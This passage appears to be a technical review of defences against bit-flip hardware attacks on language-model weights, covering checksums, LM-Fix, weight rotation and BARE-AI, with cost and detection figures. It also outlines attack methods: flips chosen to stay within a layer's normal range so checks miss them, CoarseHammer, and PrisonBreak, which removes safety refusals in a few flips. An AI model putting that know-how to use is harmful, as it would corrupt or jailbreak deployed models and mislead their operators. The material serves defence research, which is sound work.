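Flipping an exponent bit therefore multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two. The table shows the effect on a weight of 0.02, whose stored exponent is 121.

| Bit flipped | New value |
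|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | About 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit worth 64, 32, 16 or 8 | Less than 0.0001 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.32 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0.08 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.01 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |

Flipping the top exponent bit does far more damage than flipping the sign bit, which comes first in memory, but it can also expose the attack. When Guo and colleagues used an ordinary gradient search on BF16 models in their TFL tests, the first flip caused a runtime error. TFL therefore considers only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range. For example, it might flip the exponent bit worth 4 in a weight of 0.02, multiplying the weight by 16.

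A checksum can read each weight's 16 bits as an integer and add these integers exactly. The bit that adds 128 to the exponent then adds 2¹⁴ to the integer, and the bit that adds 4 to the exponent adds 2⁹. The checksum shouldn't add the floating-point values themselves, because rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition.

If RADAR's rule were applied to the top exponent bit, the check would keep the bits of the sum worth 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. It would detect every lone flip of the sign bit or the top exponent bit. But a flip worth 2⁹ changes those two bits of the sum only about once in 32 times, so the check would miss most of the flips that keep weights in range.

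Keeping all nine bits of the sum from 2⁷ to 2¹⁵ would catch any lone flip in the sign or exponent. For 7 billion weights in groups of 512, these signatures would take up 15.4 MB, compared with 3.4 MB for two-bit signatures. A remainder would be more compact:

R = M mod 3

No power of two is divisible by 3, so flipping any single bit changes R, which fits in two bits. This rule is a new calculation and has not been published as a defence. With a random mask, it misses two flips in the same group half the time, as RADAR does for two MSB flips. It misses three flips a quarter of the time, whereas RADAR catches any three MSB flips.

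The remainder also reacts to harmless flips in the lowest fraction bits. That is acceptable if an alarm triggers a reload, but not if it zeroes 512 weights.

### Four-bit weights

A 4-bit two's-complement weight ranges from −8 to 7, and flipping its MSB changes it by 8. For example, a weight of 2, stored as 0010, becomes −6, stored as 1010. RADAR's signature formulas become

S_A = floor(M/16) mod 2

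S_B = floor(M/8) mod 2

These formulas detect MSB flips exactly as the originals do for 8-bit weights. If a defender kept the old divisors of 256 and 128, the signature would catch only about one in 16 lone MSB flips. The signatures take up the same space as before, but that space is twice as large a share of the model because the weights are half the size.

LIMA also works with 4-bit integers. It would take the lowest four bits of the sum and compare the upper two with the lower two. This would catch every single bit flip except about a quarter of those in the lowest bit.

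Some 4-bit formats use a lookup table instead of place values. In the floating-point table that Xu and colleagues attacked, 0000 stands for 0, 0010 for 8, 0100 for 4 and 1000 for −0. Flipping the top bit of a zero weight therefore leaves its value unchanged, while flipping the second-lowest bit turns it into 8.

Flipping only top bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no noticeable effect, even after 500 flips. Flipping the most damaging bit in each chosen weight severely reduced accuracy after 40 flips. A check on the top bit would therefore protect the wrong bit. Summing the weights' codes as integers and taking the remainder after division by 3 would catch any single flip here too.

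Storing the main weights in fewer bits doesn't stop CoarseHammer. When Abumandour and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with its main weights stored in 6 bits and in 4 bits, the attack succeeded in 96% of runs with each format.

### The cost of checking billions of weights

Xu and colleagues call scanning billions of parameters "prohibitively expensive", but they give no timings. *Rotated Robustness* timed RADAR on language models, using groups of 512 weights and an Nvidia H200 GPU. The signatures added 0.049% to the model's size, but in a model with 70 billion weights even that can strain on-chip memory.

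The added time depends on which stage the model is in. In the prefill stage, it reads the prompt, processing many tokens (words or parts of words) at once. In the decode stage, it writes the answer one token at a time. The test ran eight conversations together, each with a prompt of about 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Prefill without a check | Added by RADAR | One decode step without a check | Added by RADAR |
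|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 32.93 ms | 2.2% | 4.33 ms | −1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 202.20 ms | 3.4% | 13.85 ms | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 912.48 ms | 4.4% | 35.73 ms | 123.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 | 1,524.59 ms | 4.9% | 55.39 ms | 130.8% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the check takes about 40 ms in prefill and 44 ms in decode. Prefill and a single decode step each go through the weights once, but prefill processes about 16,000 tokens and the decode step only eight. Xu and colleagues' objection is therefore wrong for prefill but reasonable for running such a check at every decode step.

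The check could be made faster. The H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, enough to read all of Qwen2.5-7B's checked weights in about 1.4 ms, so most of the 44 ms comes from how the software computes the sums. The test also ran the check separately before each multiplication, which meant reading the weights twice. A combined program could read them once, adding them up as it loads them for the multiplication. Its groups would need to match the blocks of weights the GPU loads, and it would have to hold back each layer's output until the check finished.

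A defender can also check less often. Checking once every 100 decode steps would add about 1.2% to Qwen2.5-7B's decoding time and leave less than four seconds between checks. Yao and colleagues' Rowhammer attack averaged about five seconds per flip, so it would rarely make two flips in that time. The server could hold back the text generated since the last check until the next one passed.

### LM-Fix

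LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand and colleagues, checks the model's output instead of its weights. After each answer, it runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. If they differ, it repairs the model and reruns the prompt.

They injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. The table shows some results for a 200-token test input. The added time is relative to the time needed to generate an answer of up to 200 tokens.

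| Model | Format | Flips detected | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini | 8-bit integer | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit floating point | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32-bit floating point | 96.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BF16 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16-bit floating point | 91.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and did not meaningfully affect perplexity. RADAR's two-bit signature would catch only about a quarter of random flips in 8-bit weights, but it catches every lone MSB flip. LM-Fix should also detect many flips in normalisation weights and biases, because these affect the test output too.

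LM-Fix's main weakness is likely to be in checking mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A test input can't reveal a flip in weights it doesn't use, whereas RADAR can check whichever weights the model loads. LM-Fix also needs the hardware to reproduce the test output exactly, or models without bit flips will fail the check.

To repair a model, LM-Fix takes four steps:

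1. Clear the cache and repeat the test, in case the error was only there.
2. Compare each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layers.
3. Find the damaged columns of each layer's weight matrix, then rotate the matrix by 90 degrees and find the damaged rows.
4. Solve linear equations for the original weights where those rows and columns cross. The calculation reads the weights' bits as integers, so rounding can't introduce errors.

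LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. Its reference data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. For 7 billion 8-bit weights, that is 133 to 350 MB, which would usually have to stay in DRAM, where an attacker could corrupt it. LM-Fix detected and repaired every tested case of PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's safety refusals with 5 to 25 bit flips.

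### Rotating the weights

The defence proposed in *Rotated Robustness* makes flips less harmful instead of detecting them. If X is a layer's input and W its weight matrix, the layer computes XW. The defender chooses a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so that

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender stores QᵀW instead of W, and the program multiplies each input by Q as the model runs. The result is the same apart from rounding, but Q spreads each large input channel over many others, so a single weight no longer multiplies the full value. In a layer with 4,096 channels, full mixing reduces one channel's contribution to any single product by a factor of 64.

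Without a defence, progressive bit search raised the perplexity of all eight tested models above 100 within 18 flips. With rotation, six of the eight stayed below 100 after 100 flips, and Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose only from about 5.2 to 5.3. Recreating the effect of a single damaging flip took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. On the four models timed with RADAR, rotation increased prefill time by 5.2% to 14.1% and decode time by 0.5% to 9.8%.

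Rotation leaves the flipped bits in place and doesn't protect normalisation weights, so CoarseHammer could still succeed. A defender could combine rotation with a grouped checksum, since the rotated weights are still integers. Zeroing might then be safer because no single channel would dominate, but this combination needs testing.

### BARE-AI

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose hardware counters that record statistics of each layer's output, such as how many values are close to zero. A small classifier on the chip classifies these statistics as normal or abnormal. If they are abnormal, the system finds the layers that have changed most and resets the extreme weights in each to that layer's average, which is usually close to zero.

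For 32-bit floating-point weights, BARE-AI detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips, 90% to 93% of sign flips and 70% to 75% of fraction flips. Detection rates on language models ranged from 74% to 95%. Unlike a checksum, BARE-AI also raises false alarms, which occurred in around 3% to 4% of checks on healthy models in several tests.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that BARE-AI adds less than 4% to chip area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to inference time. These figures are for a small neural network on the chip, but the detection rates come from a larger set of classifiers running in software, so the chip version may detect fewer attacks.

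### Whether zeroing is safe

Zeroing works best when the original weight was small. If an MSB flip turns an 8-bit weight of 100 into −28, zeroing reduces the error only from 128 steps to 100. Zeroing halves the error from a sign flip in a floating-point weight, however large the weight.

Healthy weights in the same group can matter even more. The most active channel in the Qwen2.5-7B example reached a value of 141, so erasing a healthy weight of 10 steps on that channel can cause as much error as 11 MSB flips on a channel with a value of 1. The interleaving problem described above could put 512 weights from such a channel in one group, and zeroing the group would erase them all.

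*Rotated Robustness* tested RADAR on eight models using a progressive bit search. Zeroing gave several of them better protection during the first flips, but all eight exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips. More flips sometimes lowered the perplexity, perhaps because they changed which groups RADAR detected and zeroed. The test doesn't separate the harm caused by zeroing from the harm caused by missed flips.

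When random errors hit 0.03% of all weight bits, perplexity with zeroing rose above 100 in all 1,000 trials on each of four models. Without a defence, this happened in only 0.1% to 3.4% of trials. On Qwen2.5-7B, this error rate meant about 15.7 million flips across 12.7 million groups. RADAR would flag roughly a quarter of those groups, so zeroing would erase about a quarter of the weights. A Rowhammer attack would make far fewer flips, but the result shows why a system needs a limit on how many groups it may zero.

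After 100 flips, BARE-AI's repair raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. A sign flip leaves a weight's magnitude unchanged, so a filter for extreme weights can't distinguish a large weight whose sign has flipped from a healthy one.

For language models, reloading weights is therefore a better default than zeroing them. A drive that reads 3.5 GB per second can load 7 billion 8-bit weights in two seconds.
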